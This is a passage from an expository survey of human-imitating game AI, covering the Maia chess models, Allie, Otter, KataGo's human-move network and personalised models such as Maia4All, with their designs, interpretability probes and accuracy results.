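Tang and colleagues also removed parts of the design to see how much each contributes. The accuracy of the version trained on the older data fell from 52.74% to 52.09% without the auxiliary output, and to 51.75% without the attention stage. The network without attention received the embeddings alongside the board features, just before the outputs, and did worse than the best-suited Maias. Giving a network the players' ratings was therefore not enough on its own to replace the nine specialists. The test does not isolate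 the effect of the shifted queries, though, because removing the attention blocks also made the network shallower.

The player's own rating affects Maia-2's predictions much more than the opponent's does. Changing only the player's rating altered Maia-2's first choice in up to 22% of positions, while changing the opponent's altered it in at most 6%. Maia 1100 and Maia 1900, which were trained separately, disagreed in 35% of positions. The two tests used different positions, but the drop from 35% to 22% suggests that a good part of the earlier disagreement came from the separate training rather than from differences in skill.

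People seem to notice little difference between playing Maia-2 and playing the older Maia models. When players on Lichess challenged one of the project's bots, Tang and colleagues randomly gave them either an old Maia or Maia-2. Players asked for a rematch 40.3% of the time with the old models and 41.2% with Maia-2.

### What changes inside the network

Maia-2 may play worse at a low rating setting because the network represents less about the position, or because it makes less use of what it represents. Tang and colleagues investigated this with probes. A probe is a simple formula fitted to predict a fact about the board from the numbers inside a network. If its predictions are accurate, the network represents that fact in an easily readable form.

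They placed probes just before and just after the attention stage. Only the results after it can depend on the rating setting. There, as the rating setting rose, probes became more accurate for Stockfish's overall evaluation of the position and for its evaluation of how well the pieces stand. Accuracy stayed flat for simpler facts, such as whether the player has two bishops or can capture the opponent's queen. Similarly, a novice can see a bishop as well as a master can but judges the position less well. Tang and colleagues suggest that attention may degrade the evaluation to match the players' imperfections.

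A later study from the same laboratory complicates that account. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at its lowest setting and finds the best move at higher ones. They trained probes for 172 yes-or-no concepts, such as whether a particular piece is under threat. In 94% of the positions, the moves predicted at high settings dealt with at least one concept that the moves predicted at low settings did not. Yet the probes were about 96% accurate on average at every rating setting, so the network still represents the threat to a piece at the setting where Maia-2 leaves that piece to be captured.

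Jiao and colleagues next tested whether that information was enough to produce the better move. They froze the rest of the network and retrained only the last layer, which converts the internal numbers into scores for moves. They did this separately for each of 71 concepts and tested the results on new positions. For ratings below 1200, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. The starting figure is low because they had chosen positions that the lowest setting gets wrong. The share still reached 80.0% when they trained the layer only on internal numbers from the highest setting and applied it at the low ones. A layer trained for one concept did not help with the others, and on average it did worse than the original layer from 1200 upwards, so the retraining had not simply produced a stronger player.

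They also tried amplifying the internal features most closely linked to a concept, without retraining any part of Maia-2. This raised the share of best moves at ratings below 1200 to 42.7%, while amplifying randomly chosen features raised it only to 16.3%.

The two sets of probes do not contradict each other outright. An overall evaluation combines many considerations, while the 172 concepts are facts about the current board, and Jiao and colleagues did not test plans that unfold over several moves. But the later study does rule out using Maia-2 to model what a learner knows, as opposed to what the learner will do. When a novice leaves a knight to be captured, Maia-2 may correctly predict the mistake even though its internal state represents the threat. That state therefore gives no evidence about whether the novice overlooked the threat or saw it and chose the wrong reply, and a coach would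 treat the two cases differently.

### Maia-3: squares as tokens

Monroe and colleagues published Maia-3 in 2026. Like Maia-2, it is a single network that takes the players' ratings as inputs, but it has a different internal design, called Chessformer. Chessformer is a transformer, a type of network that is built mainly from attention and processes its input as a set of units called tokens. Its tokens are the 64 squares of the board, whereas Maia-2's attention stage uses whole feature maps as tokens.

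In Maia-3, each square starts as a list of 352 numbers. Twelve of them record which piece, if any, is there now, and 84 record the same for the seven previous positions. The other 256 are the embeddings of the two players' ratings and are the same for every square. Maia-3 therefore has the ratings from the first layer on, whereas Maia-2 adds them only after the network has processed the board.

Attention by itself has no notion of where a token is. Language models usually deal with this by adding information about the distance between words, but distance is a poor guide in chess. The squares a1 and h8 are as far apart as two squares can be, and a bishop on one attacks the other if the diagonal is open. Monroe and colleagues therefore add a second term, the Geometric Attention Bias, to the usual score:

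score(i, j) = q_i · k_j / √d + B_ij

Here i and j are squares, and B is a 64 by 64 table of biases that the network calculates for each position. The network compresses the whole board into a short summary and uses it to mix a set of learned 64 by 64 templates, so the mixture can change during a game. In one attention head of the version built for Leela, the biases cover many kinds of piece movement early in the game and mostly king moves in the endgame, when kings become active.

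Monroe and colleagues give an example with a white rook on c1. The ordinary scores pick out important pieces anywhere on the board, and the biases pick out squares that a rook on c1 could reach. Together, they direct the rook's attention to a pinned black knight on c5, which cannot safely move. In small versions of the network, replacing the adaptive biases with fixed ones lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 0.8 percentage points. The output also uses the squares, scoring every pair of starting square and destination, with an extra term for pawn promotions.

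### A rating as a mixture

Maia-3 has no separate embedding for each band. It learns only two, a weak one for a rating of 0 and a strong one for a rating of 5000, and mixes them according to the player's rating k:

e_k = γ e_weak + (1 − γ) e_strong, where γ = (5000 − k) / 5000

For a player rated 1500, γ is 3500/5000, so the embedding is 0.7 times the weak embedding plus 0.3 times the strong one. At 1600 the proportions are 0.68 and 0.32. Zhang and colleagues had introduced this scheme in Allie, a model that processes a game as a sequence of moves, much as a language model processes text.

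Tang and colleagues had argued against feeding in the rating as a number. They held that behavior does not change in proportion to rating and that players within a band share habits and typical mistakes, so each band should have its own embedding. This lets the network learn from the data how much 1400 and 1500 differ. But the embeddings don't specify that 1400 lies between 1300 and 1500, and players rated 1500 and 1599 are treated as identical while 1599 and 1600 are separated.

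The mixture builds in the order of the ratings, but behavior need not change linearly with rating. Only the input is linear. The later layers are nonlinear and can learn, for example, that a certain mistake stays about as common up to 1500 and then quickly disappears. Monroe and colleagues note that a single number could represent everything the mixture can, but they prefer the mixture because it is more flexible for other uses, such as modeling individual styles. The endpoints do not correspond to real players, whose ratings run from about 600 to 2600 (γ from 0.88 to 0.48), so there is no reason to expect superhuman moves at a setting of 5000.

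A single model was motivated by the need for smoother predictions, but Monroe and colleagues tested only accuracy and perplexity and did not repeat the counts of monotonic and transitional positions. It is therefore unsettled whether mixtures produce smoother predictions than bands, as one would expect from a smooth input.

### How well Maia-3 predicts

The improvement in accuracy is clear. Monroe and colleagues used Zhang and colleagues' test set of 884,049 positions from 2022 blitz games, which leaves out each game's opening moves and moves made in time trouble. The figures have a margin of error of about 0.1 percentage points.

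| Model | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-3, large | 79 million | 57.1% |
| Maia-3, medium | 23 million | 56.6% |
| Allie, with search | 355 million | 55.9% |
| Allie, without search | 355 million | 55.7% |
| Maia-3, small | 5 million | 55.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 175 billion | 53.7% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | 52.0% |
| Maia, version closest to the player's rating | 92 million | 51.6% |

The medium Maia-3 is the same size as Maia-2, but its move-matching accuracy is 4.6 percentage points higher. Some of this gain comes from past positions, which Maia-2 does not receive. They added 1.4 points in the small Maia-3, and *Otter* (2026) attributes an even larger gain to them in a different network. Without them, the small Maia-3 still reached 54.0%, 2 points above a Maia-2 more than four times its size. The type of game may account for part of that difference, since the original paper's Maia-2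 learned from rapid games, while Maia-3 learned from blitz games, which also make up the test set. Even GPT-3.5, an old general-purpose language model from OpenAI that had access to the earlier moves, did better than Maia-2 here.

Maia-3 also covers a wider range of players. Monroe and colleagues balanced its training games across 22 rating bands, from below 600 to above 2600, whereas Maia-2 grouped together everyone rated 2000 or more. For very strong players, Maia-3 is up to 5 percentage points more accurate than the best earlier model without search. On their page for Maia-2, Tang and colleagues now recommend Maia-3 for new projects.

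Maia-3's forecast of a game's result could be as useful to a teacher as its predicted moves. According to CSSLab's *Maia-3* page, the program predicts the chances of a win, draw or loss in a game between people, and the user can set each player's rating separately. Lichess's conversion from centipawns to percentages assumes players rated 2300, whereas Maia-3 can estimate the result for two players rated 1500. A position that is winning with perfect play may be close to even for them.

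Monroe and colleagues used the same design for the network that made Leela over 100 rating points stronger. They measured the gain by playing the new version against one with an older convolutional network of nearly the same size. In 2,000 games at the fastest of three speeds, the new version won 846, lost 223 and drew the rest, a lead of 112 points. At the slowest speed, the lead was 105. The two applications share no trained parameters, but they represent the chessboard in the same way, and this improved both of a tutor's models, the domain model and the student model.

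### Models from outside the project

Separate networks for each level can reach this accuracy without skill conditioning. *ChessMimic* returns to using a small network for each 100-point rating band, and gives it the recent moves and the clock as well as the position. It predicts moves more accurately than Maia-2 in every band, and with 9 million parameters its accuracy falls between those of the small and medium versions of Maia-3. This fits the earlier comparison between Maia-2 and the best-suited Maias, where sharing one network across levels added little accuracy by itself. A network trained for one level is enough for predicting a 1500-rated player's next move, so the reason to use a single model is to compare levels.

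A hobbyist's project provides an outside check on Maia-3 itself. Johnson, in *Nova*, a forum post from April 2026, describes a transformer that predicts moves from the position and the player's rating, without search or game history. It learned from 500 million Lichess positions, about one eighteenth as many as Maia-2. Johnson tested three models on 100,000 positions from each of six rating groups, all from games played in March 2026:

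| Model | First choice matches the move | Average probability of the move |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-3 | 54.8% | 42.1% |
| Nova | 54.6% | 42.5% |
| Maia-2 | 50.3% | 38.4% |

Johnson was testing his own model, Nova, and he compared it with the Maia-3 on the project's website, which may not be the full version. Even so, the test confirms on fresh games that Maia-3 is well ahead of Maia-2, by 4.5 percentage points. Nova did better for players below 1700 and Maia-3 for those above. That fits the apparent ceiling on accuracy for weaker players, which a modest network can get close to. Like both Maia teams, Johnson concluded that the rarer ratings need far more weight in the training data than a random sample of games would give them.

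### The same method in Go

Amateur ranks in the board game Go run from about 20 kyu for a beginner to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan to 9 dan. Since July 2024, KataGo, a superhuman Go program, has offered a second network that predicts human moves. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks* page, this one network covers players of all ranks and many periods of history. Programs that imitated human Go players existed long before, but they needed a different network or bot for each level, according to the announcement *KataGo v1.15.x*.

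The release notes show how the predictions change with rank in one position. For 20-kyu players, the network predicts that Black will answer White's last move by playing next to it. At 1 dan, it predicts moves that show a sense of good local shape. At 9 dan, it predicts an attack on the exact weak point in White's position, one of the best moves on the board.

In *Is KataGo HumanSL All You Need for Imitating Human Players' Moves*, Hsueh and Ikeda (2024) tested the network more systematically, on 1,000 games for each rank from 18 kyu to 9 dan. As with Maia, the network predicted the moves of players of a given rank most accurately when set to that rank or one close to it, and KataGo's ordinary self-play network mostly did worse. With the matching setting, accuracy rose from 40.0% for 16-kyu players to 56.3% for 9-dan players. Skill conditioning thus works in Go as well as chess, at least for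 predicting moves. Hsueh and Ikeda did not measure coherence, so it is not yet known whether predictions for one position change smoothly with rank in Go.

They did find the same mismatch between predicting and playing that makes Maia 1100 stronger than the players it imitates. They had the network play three established Go programs, set each time to its opponent's rank. When it always played its most probable move, it won between 83% and 98% of the games. When it picked moves at random according to their probabilities, it won only 25% to 39%, presumably because a single terrible move can lose a game. They fixed this by raising each probability to a power slightly above 1 and rescaling, which slightly favors the likelier moves. A power of 1.2, for example, turns probabilities of 60% and 40% into 62% and 38%. With powers between 1.05 and 1.2, the network won about half its games. For Nova,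 Johnson instead used a filter that removes enough of the worse moves that the engine makes serious mistakes about as often as people with the chosen rating.

Human-like models are also limited in how well they imitate strong players. KataGo's description compares the network's predictions to a top player's "first instinct with no reading", where reading is the Go term for looking ahead. Hsueh and Ikeda found that blending in the self-play network raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points on professional games from 2012 and by 2.0 points on those from 2022.

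The largest correction was for weak players, and it concerned the distance between moves rather than strength. People tend to reply close to the opponent's last stone, beginners most of all, but the network's predicted moves were on average much too far away. Hsueh and Ikeda gave more weight to nearby moves, which raised accuracy by 6.8 percentage points at 16 kyu and by 1.5 at 9 dan. In one game between 1-kyu players, the network had given a 72% probability to a valuable push through Black's line of stones elsewhere on the board and 8% to White's actual move, right next to Black's last stone. The correction changed these probabilities to 24% and 41%. The network receives the current position and the players' ranks but not the preceding positions, so its original predictions did not account for the local fight the players were in.

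## Game history, clock time and variation: what a rating leaves out

KataGo's human-move network predicted that weak players would reply too far across the board, partly because it did not receive the preceding positions. A rating leaves out this history, as well as the time on the clock and differences in how players choose moves. Two 1500-rated players may reach the same position by different routes, one with eight minutes left and the other with eight seconds, and one may calculate several moves ahead while the other plays on instinct. Developers have added these inputs to human-move models more or less one at a time, so it is possible to estimate what each contributes.

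### Recent moves

The current position, plus a few details such as castling rights and repetitions, contains everything a player needs to find the best move. Tang and colleagues left past positions out of Maia-2 for this reason. They accepted that people's choices may depend on how a position arose, but called the effect "anecdotally small". Leaving out past positions made Maia-2 faster to train and let it make predictions for a puzzle or textbook diagram with no game history.

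Recent moves had a fairly large effect on accuracy, adding about 3 percentage points for McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's first Maia and 1.4 for the small Maia-3. Monroe and colleagues also tested a version of the small Maia-3 with 31 past positions instead of seven. It did no better, so the useful information seems to be in the last few moves.

Past moves improve Maia-3's predictions most for weak players, and the benefit shrinks steadily as the rating rises. Monroe and colleagues suggest that past moves reveal something about the player, which matters more at levels where players are less consistent. Another, simpler reason may be that weak players react mostly to what has just happened. A position doesn't show which piece moved last, so a model without history can't distinguish a new threat from one that has been on the board for five moves.

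A player's moves reveal something about their level. In *Predicting Human Chess Moves*, Zhong, Huang and Greenberg (2025) trained a simple statistical model of move sequences for each of seven rating groups. For each new game, they chose the model that gave the game's first 16 plies the highest probability. This identified the right group 31.7% of the time, compared with 14% for a random guess. But Maia-3 already receives the players' ratings, so what the moves reveal about level can only refine that information.

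Otter, a model from August 2026, processes history separately from the board. A small transformer takes the last 20 moves and produces a summary of the game so far, plus a representation of each move. Attention then lets every square of the board draw on the individual moves. *Otter* reports a test on 1.1 million positions from rapid games played in February 2025, divided equally among 11 rating bands. Adding history raised accuracy from 47.61% to 52.85%, and the gain was nearly the same at every level, unlike in Maia-3.

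The paper goes too far in concluding that ignoring history is the main bottleneck for models like Maia-2. Maia-2 uses no history and reached 53.25% accuracy on its own test set, slightly more than Otter with history but no clock. Otter's baseline of 47.61%, with neither input, therefore looks weak, and the move list may partly supply information that a better network would extract from the board. Openings also inflate the benefit of adding history and clock. Together they improved accuracy by 7.6 points overall but by 12.6 points in the first ten plies, which most other tests leave out. Without those plies, the combined gain would be about 6.7 points.

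Otter's results do agree with Maia-3's on how many past moves a model needs. The complete Otter matched 54.03% of players' moves when given only the last five moves, 54.95% when given ten and 55.23% when given all 20.

A teacher who sets puzzles has no game history to give the model. Monroe and colleagues prepared Maia-3 for this by hiding a random amount of the history in 5% of training examples, which lowered accuracy by less than 0.05 percentage points. Maia-3 can therefore make predictions for an isolated position, though presumably somewhat less accurately than for a position from a game in progress.

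### The clock

Most human-move models do not receive a player's remaining time as input. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, point out that the Maia models' training data excludes severe time pressure. In the Lichess sample game, Black had 23 seconds left, which is below the 30-second cutoff for the training games of both the first Maia and Maia-3. Allie's training data does include severe time pressure, but the model receives the game's time limit and not the time remaining.

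Otter has two time inputs. One is the game's format, with a learned embedding for each of five categories. The other describes the clock at the moment of the move, using two fractions:

f₁ = time left / starting time

f₂ = increment / starting time

The increment is the number of seconds a player receives for each move. In a ten-minute game with a five-second increment, a player with 30 seconds left has f₁ = 30/600 = 0.05 and f₂ = 5/600, or about 0.008. Dividing by the starting time puts different formats on one scale, so f₁ is 0.5 when half the starting time remains, in both a 10-minute and a 15-minute game. Otter converts the two fractions into a list of 64 numbers and joins it to the format, the ratings and the summary of past moves. The combined list shifts the queries in every attention block, much as the ratings alone do in Maia-2. Adding both time inputs raised accuracy by a further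 2.38 percentage points, to 55.23%, with a gain of between 2.1 and 2.5 points in every rating band.

Dziwniel and Lu ran a more tightly controlled test and found a smaller benefit. They trained two networks, both with the size and basic design of the medium Maia-3 model, on the same games for the same number of steps. One received the time limit, both players' clocks and the time spent on each of the last eight plies, while the other received zeros instead. They tested both on about 1.5 million positions from games played in May 2026, including very fast games.

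| Share of starting time left | Accuracy with time inputs | Gain from time inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | 54.76% | +0.58 points |
| 20% to 50% | 59.41% | +0.81 points |
| 5% to 20% | 59.60% | +1.15 points |
| Below 5% | 59.05% | +2.45 points |
| All positions | 56.19% | +0.73 points |

The overall gain is less than a third of Otter's. The networks and games differ too much to say why, but Dziwniel and Lu repeated a shorter version of the experiment three times with similar results, so the lower figure is probably the better estimate. The effect is much larger in the last seconds than overall. That may be why Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, who averaged over all amounts of time left, found that the clock barely helped to predict blunders in simple endings.

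The clock has a clearer effect on the quality of the predicted moves. Dziwniel and Lu sampled moves from both networks' predicted probabilities and judged them with Stockfish. In positions with less than 5% of the time left, people blundered on 11.6% of moves, the network with the clock on 11.4%, and the network without it on 9.5%. When Dziwniel and Lu gave the network with the clock the same positions but a false reading that showed plenty of time, its rate fell to 9.0%, a change that only the time inputs can explain.

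A teacher could use the same method to diagnose a mistake. Suppose a model finds that 2000-rated players often miss the right move in the sample game with 23 seconds left but seldom with five minutes left. Black should then probably work on using time better. If they miss it about as often at both times, Black may need to study the tactic. But Dziwniel and Lu tested large groups of positions, so their results do not establish that this comparison is reliable for a single position.

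### Comparing the accuracies

Otter's 55.23% and Maia-3's 57.1% come from different test sets, so they don't show which model is better. Otter's test used rapid games and kept the openings, while Maia-3's blitz test left out the openings and time trouble.

The choice of positions alone can change the result by as much as the difference between these two figures. Dziwniel and Lu ran the large Maia-3 on three selections of positions from May 2026 and compared it with their own network of the same size:

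| Positions | Maia-3 | Dziwniel and Lu's network |
|---|---|---|
| Blitz, without openings or time trouble | 57.46% | 57.88% |
| All blitz positions | 57.04% | 57.60% |
| All speeds | 55.45% | 56.79% |

The same Maia-3 model is 2 percentage points less accurate in the last row than in the first. Dziwniel and Lu's network is slightly more accurate even on the kind of position that Maia-3 was trained on, and its lead grows to 4.9 points when players have less than 5% of their time left. Most of that lead comes from the clock data, since it shrank by 4.3 points when Dziwniel and Lu replaced the clock readings and recent move times with those from other, randomly chosen positions.

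### Thinking ahead

Players also calculate, and a network that makes one pass through a position may not capture this. Search made Maia's predictions worse in McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's test but improved them in a test by Jacob and colleagues, who used the same networks. The most likely explanation is that Jacob and colleagues' search stayed closer to the human policy.

In each simulation, their search follows the move a with the highest value of

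Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

Here Q(a) is the average result of the move in earlier simulations, and P(a) is the probability that Maia gives it. N is the total number of simulations from the position, and n(a) is the number that tried this move. The constant c sets the weight of P(a), so a larger c makes the search favor moves that people are likely to play over moves that have had better results in the simulations.

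Zhang and colleagues describe the outcome of such a search as, in the limit, the policy π that maximizes

Σ Q(a) π(a) − λ D(π ‖ P)

The first term is the expected result. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π departs from the human policy P. λ sets the penalty for departing, which rises with c and falls as the number of simulations grows. The solution multiplies each move's human probability by exp(Q/λ) and rescales the products to add up to 100%.

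Suppose 60% of players recapture with a pawn and 40% with a knight, and the search rates the knight recapture 0.2 higher on a scale from −1 to +1. With λ = 1, the knight's probability rises only to 45%. With λ = 0.1, it rises to 83%, and the prediction depends more on the search than on what players usually do.

Jacob and colleagues used 50 simulations per move and tried several values of c. Each Maia in the table predicts the moves of players from its own rating band.

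| Model | No search | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 50.8% | 47.4% |
| Maia 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 50.1% |
| Maia 1900 | 53.2% | 54.0% | 54.3% | 52.4% |

Search barely helps with 1100-rated players, and it loses almost 4 points when it strays too far from their habits. This fits the losses that McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found. For 1900-rated players, the best setting gives the search more freedom and adds 1.1 points. The benefit also tends to grow with thinking time. At 1900, it was 0.8 points in three-minute games and 1.7 in ten-minute games. One would expect both patterns if stronger players calculate more and everyone calculates more when there is time.

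The search also made the model much stronger. With c = 2, Maia 1900 scored 88% against the same network without search. Search can thus make a model both stronger and more human-like, which is useful at the top of Maia's range, where the raw network plays worse than the people it learned from. Search improved predictions even more when a Maia model predicted players above its own rating band. Jacob and colleagues infer that as people improve, their moves change in roughly the way that a little search changes a model's moves.

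### Allie's variable search

A fixed number of simulations treats an obvious recapture like the critical decision of the game. People don't, and Zhang and colleagues designed Allie to follow them. From the sequence of moves so far, Allie predicts the next move, the result of the game and the number of seconds a person would think. It then sets the number of simulations in proportion to the predicted time:

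simulations = k × predicted seconds, rounded down

Zhang and colleagues chose k so that Allie would run an average of 50 simulations per move. If the average predicted time were 5 seconds, k would be 10, so a recapture predicted to take 1 second would get 10 simulations and a decision predicted to take 20 seconds would get 200. They also scaled the constant c so that a longer search stays as close to the human policy as a short one. The predicted times are reasonably good, with a correlation of 0.70 with people's actual times, but they tend to be too short.

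The variable search improves move-matching accuracy only slightly, and only for players rated 2300 and above. Its effect on playing strength is much larger. Zhang and colleagues tested this in 7,483 blitz games on Lichess against 2,412 people rated from 1000 to 2600. They compared four versions of Allie and the Maia model closest to each opponent's rating. Three versions of Allie used the opponent's rating as their setting. The fourth used a setting of 2500 and always played its most probable move, to test how strong the network could be without search.

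The skill gap measures how well each system matched its opponents' strength. Opponents were sorted into 200-point rating groups, and the system's rating was estimated from its results against each group. The gap is the absolute difference between that estimate and the group's average rating.

| System | Average gap | Largest gap | Level shown against 1100-rated players | Level shown against 2500-rated players |
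|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allie, variable search | 49 | 95 | 1196 | 2528 |
| Allie, fixed search | 80 | 166 | 1180 | 2318 |
| Allie, no search | 127 | 351 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Closest Maia | 146 | 336 | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie, most probable move at 2500 | 328 | 677 | 1799 | 2260 |

Some of these gaps are partly noise. With five systems and eight groups, each combination has fewer than 190 games on average, and with so few games even a perfectly matched opponent would show an average gap of about 20 points. The advantage of variable search over no search is much larger than that, but its advantage over fixed search is less certain, except for the 210-point difference against 2500-rated players. Two of the baselines were also at a disadvantage, because there is no Maia above 1900 and the version in the last row was not meant to match its opponents.

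The ranking is different for beginners. Against 1100-rated players, Allie was only 34 points too strong without search, compared with 80 to 96 points for the two versions with search. The version without search may therefore be a better sparring partner for a tutor to offer a club player or beginner.

Players' comments were mostly favorable, though all the players knew they were facing a program. Several complained that Allie took too long to move when there was only one reasonable move. Allie predicts one thinking time for the whole position, whereas Dziwniel and Lu's network predicts a separate time for each candidate move, so it can play an obvious recapture quickly.

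### Predicting a group and playing like one of its members

The two versions of Allie with search have the same move-matching accuracy, 55.9%, but their performance ratings against the strongest opponents differed by 210 points. Accuracy depends only on a model's first choice in each position, so it doesn't capture the moves the model actually plays or how bad its worst ones are, both of which affect its strength.

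In a hypothetical position, 55% of 1500-rated players find the right move. The other 45% are split among five mistakes, none chosen by more than 12% of players, and each mistake lowers the chance of winning by 20 percentage points. These players lose an average of 9 percentage points (0.45 × 20). A model that always plays the most probable move loses nothing, which is the committee effect seen in Maia 1100.

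The effect reverses when most players agree on a mistake. If 55% of them take a poisoned pawn and lose 20 points, the group loses 11 points on average and the model loses 20 every time. A model of weak players is probably stronger than the players themselves because they agree on good moves more often than on any particular bad one.

This also explains why Otter's first choice is so often a sensible move when the player blundered. Even perfect probabilities would produce this pattern, because a blunder that 12% of players make ranks below any more common move. *Otter* instead attributes the pattern to training, in which blunders are rare and so receive little weight. But Dziwniel and Lu's network, also trained on human games, blunders about as often as people do when it picks moves according to its probabilities.

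The Lichess ratings of the original Maia bots show how large the distortion can be. Maia 1100 has been rated 1459 in blitz and 1510 in rapid, and Maia 1500 has reached 1662 in rapid. Maia 1900's blitz rating was 1644 on one Lichess page and 1686 on another. These ratings come from different dates, but they put the weakest bot over 350 points above the level of its training games and the strongest over 200 points below. In blitz, the two bots are about 200 points apart, although the levels of their training games differ by 800. A beginner who picks the 1100 bot as an equal opponent will probably lose most of the games.

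A blogger on Lichess found an even smaller spread on puzzles. The blogger counted a puzzle as solved if the model found the first move, and on that basis Maia 1100, 1500 and 1900 performed at ratings of 1411, 1434 and 1435. Exact calculation helps in solving puzzles, and none of the three networks does it.

The alternative is to sample, picking each move at random according to the policy. In the invented position, a model that samples goes wrong 45% of the time, as the group does. Allie without search plays this way, and its rating of 1134 against 1100-rated opponents is close to what one would hope for. But sampling makes small errors in the policy matter. If the model gives absurd moves a total probability of 1% in each position, about a third of 40-move games will contain at least one such move. The small adjustment that Hsueh and Ikeda used in Go makes these moves rarer without removing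 ordinary mistakes.

A model that samples its moves also makes each decision afresh. A person usually sticks with a plan, but the model may choose one move typical of players who would attack and the next typical of players who would defend. One player rated 1940 complained that Allie without search sometimes made moves with no clear plan. Another, rated 2038, wrote that the loss of a piece "seemed to come out of nowhere".

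A model that samples its moves may make the right number of mistakes but at the wrong times. In Dziwniel and Lu's test, people's average loss per move rose from 60 centipawns with plenty of time to 136 in severe time trouble. Without the clock time as input, the network lost more per move than people did when they had plenty of time, and about 15 centipawns less when they had almost none. With the clock time, its average loss stayed within a few centipawns of theirs throughout.

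## Modelling one player from that player's games

Recent moves and the clock explain some of why two 1500-rated players choose different moves in the same position, but the players also have different weaknesses. One may keep losing pieces to knight forks while the other trades into lost endgames. A model that distinguishes players only by rating will predict the same mistakes for both. A coach can tell them apart after reviewing many of their games, and researchers have tried to do the same by training models on one person's games.

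### Fine-tuning Maia on one person

In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned an existing Maia network by continuing its training on a single player's games. They did this separately for 400 Lichess players who had each played at least 20,000 blitz games. They trained each model on 80% of its player's games and tested it on games they had set aside.

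The researchers fine-tuned every layer of the network. Freezing some layers is common because it leaves fewer parameters to learn, but in their trials it only lowered accuracy. Which trained network they started from made surprisingly little difference, so they used Maia 1900 for everyone, including players rated 1100. Starting from random weights was much worse.

The number of games mattered a lot. The table compares each player's personal model with the Maia closest to that player's rating, excluding the first ten plies. It includes the main 400 players and some less active ones.

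| Games played | Closest Maia | Personal model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% | −3.0 points |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% | +1.8 |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% | +2.8 |
| 20,000 | 52.4% | 56.4% | +4.0 |
| 30,000 | 52.0% | 56.7% | +4.7 |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% | +5.2 |

Fine-tuning on 1,000 games made the predictions worse, probably because the network memorized the few games it had. The gain of 4 to 5 points applies only to people who have played 20,000 games or more. Even 5,000 games take about 1,000 hours to play, and fewer than 1% of Lichess players have played that many, according to *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025).

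The personal models did more than memorize their players' favorite openings. They were most accurate in the opening, but they kept a clear lead throughout the game, and by ply 30 almost none of the test positions had appeared in training. The lead also held for moves of every quality, from the best move to serious blunders. Like the ordinary Maias, the personal models predicted good moves more accurately than bad ones.

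The personal models also give higher probabilities to the moves their players made. McIlroy-Young and colleagues report an average perplexity outside the opening of 1.95 for the personal models and 2.15 for Maia 1900. These figures are probably base-2 logarithms of perplexity, since the paper also reports a value of 0.92 and a true perplexity can't be below 1. If so, the typical probability of the move played rose from about 23% to 26%.

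### Mistakes that only this player makes

McIlroy-Young and colleagues propose using the two models together to choose training positions. A program would go through a player's past blunders and keep those to which the personal model gives a higher probability than the general one. For example, it would keep a blunder to which the personal model gives 30% and Maia 1900 gives 10%, but not one to which both give 30%.

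They give three reasons for choosing these positions. The player has already made a mistake in each one, so it is difficult for that player. The personal model predicts the mistake, so it is probably a habit rather than an accident. Other players mostly avoid the mistake, so it should be possible to fix.

The last reason is the weakest. A mistake that nearly everyone at 1500 makes may lose a 1500-rated player more games than a personal quirk does, and correcting it may be what takes the player to 1600. The comparison with Maia 1900 would also label many blunders that are ordinary at 1200 as personal, because 1900-rated players seldom make them. A general model set to the player's own rating would be a better baseline. The paper proposes the idea but does not test it on learners.

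There is good evidence that such personal mistakes exist. For each of the 400 players, the researchers ran all 400 personal models on 100 of that player's games and picked the model that predicted the most moves. This identified the right player 98.3% of the time, or 98.9% when they used only the blunders. The difference is two or three players, so blunders are at least as revealing as other moves, but not clearly more so.

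### Maia4All: a personal model from 20 games

Maia4All builds a personal model of someone who has played only a few games. It starts from Maia-2, which represents each rating band with an embedding of 128 numbers, and gives each player their own embedding instead. Tang and colleagues do this in three steps.

1. They choose prototypes, the 100 most active players in each of Maia-2's 11 rating bands, or 1,100 in all. Each prototype starts with the embedding of their band. Training on up to about 2,500 of each prototype's games then adjusts both the embeddings and the rest of the network, so that the network learns to respond to differences between individuals.
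2. They train a second network to recognize which prototype played a given set of moves. For a new player, this network finds the prototypes with the most similar play, and a weighted average of their embeddings becomes the new player's starting point.
3. They freeze the main network and fine-tune only the new player's embedding on that player's moves.

The second step is easier than predicting moves, because the network only has to choose from a fixed list of people. The third step needs little data because it adjusts 128 numbers and not millions. Tang and colleagues tested the result on 110 players who were not prototypes, using 2,048 later positions from each. They also tested versions that left out some of the steps:

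| Model | 20 games | 500 games |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-2, rating only | 51.46% | 51.46% |
| Maia-2, embedding fine-tuned | 51.89% | 51.95% |
| Prototype training, rating embedding, no fine-tuning | 50.08% | 50.08% |
| Prototype training, matched embedding, no fine-tuning | 51.67% | 51.80% |
| Prototype training, rating embedding, fine-tuned | 52.49% | 53.08% |
| All three steps (Maia4All) | 53.22% | 53.65% |

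With 20 games, the full method gains 1.8 points over Maia-2, while fine-tuning Maia-2 directly gains only 0.4. Training on the prototypes first adds another 0.6, and matching the player to similar prototypes adds 0.7. Matching without fine-tuning is barely better than using the rating, so a player is not just a blend of a few other players. Fine-tuning the whole network in the last step is slightly worse with 20 games (52.97%) and slightly better with 500 (53.95%).

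The paper describes Maia4All as 250 times more data-efficient than the earlier method because it needs 20 games instead of 5,000. This is fair for a gain of about 1.8 points, which the earlier method reached with 5,000 games. But the earlier method gained 4 to 5 points with 20,000 games or more, while Maia4All improves by less than half a point between 20 games and 500. Twenty games seem to be enough to learn a player's most obvious habits, and an embedding of 128 numbers may not have room for many others. The project's website, Maia Chess, describes bots that mirror a person's style from 20 games, but a gain of 1.8 points is about one more correct prediction in every 55 moves, so the resemblance is slight.

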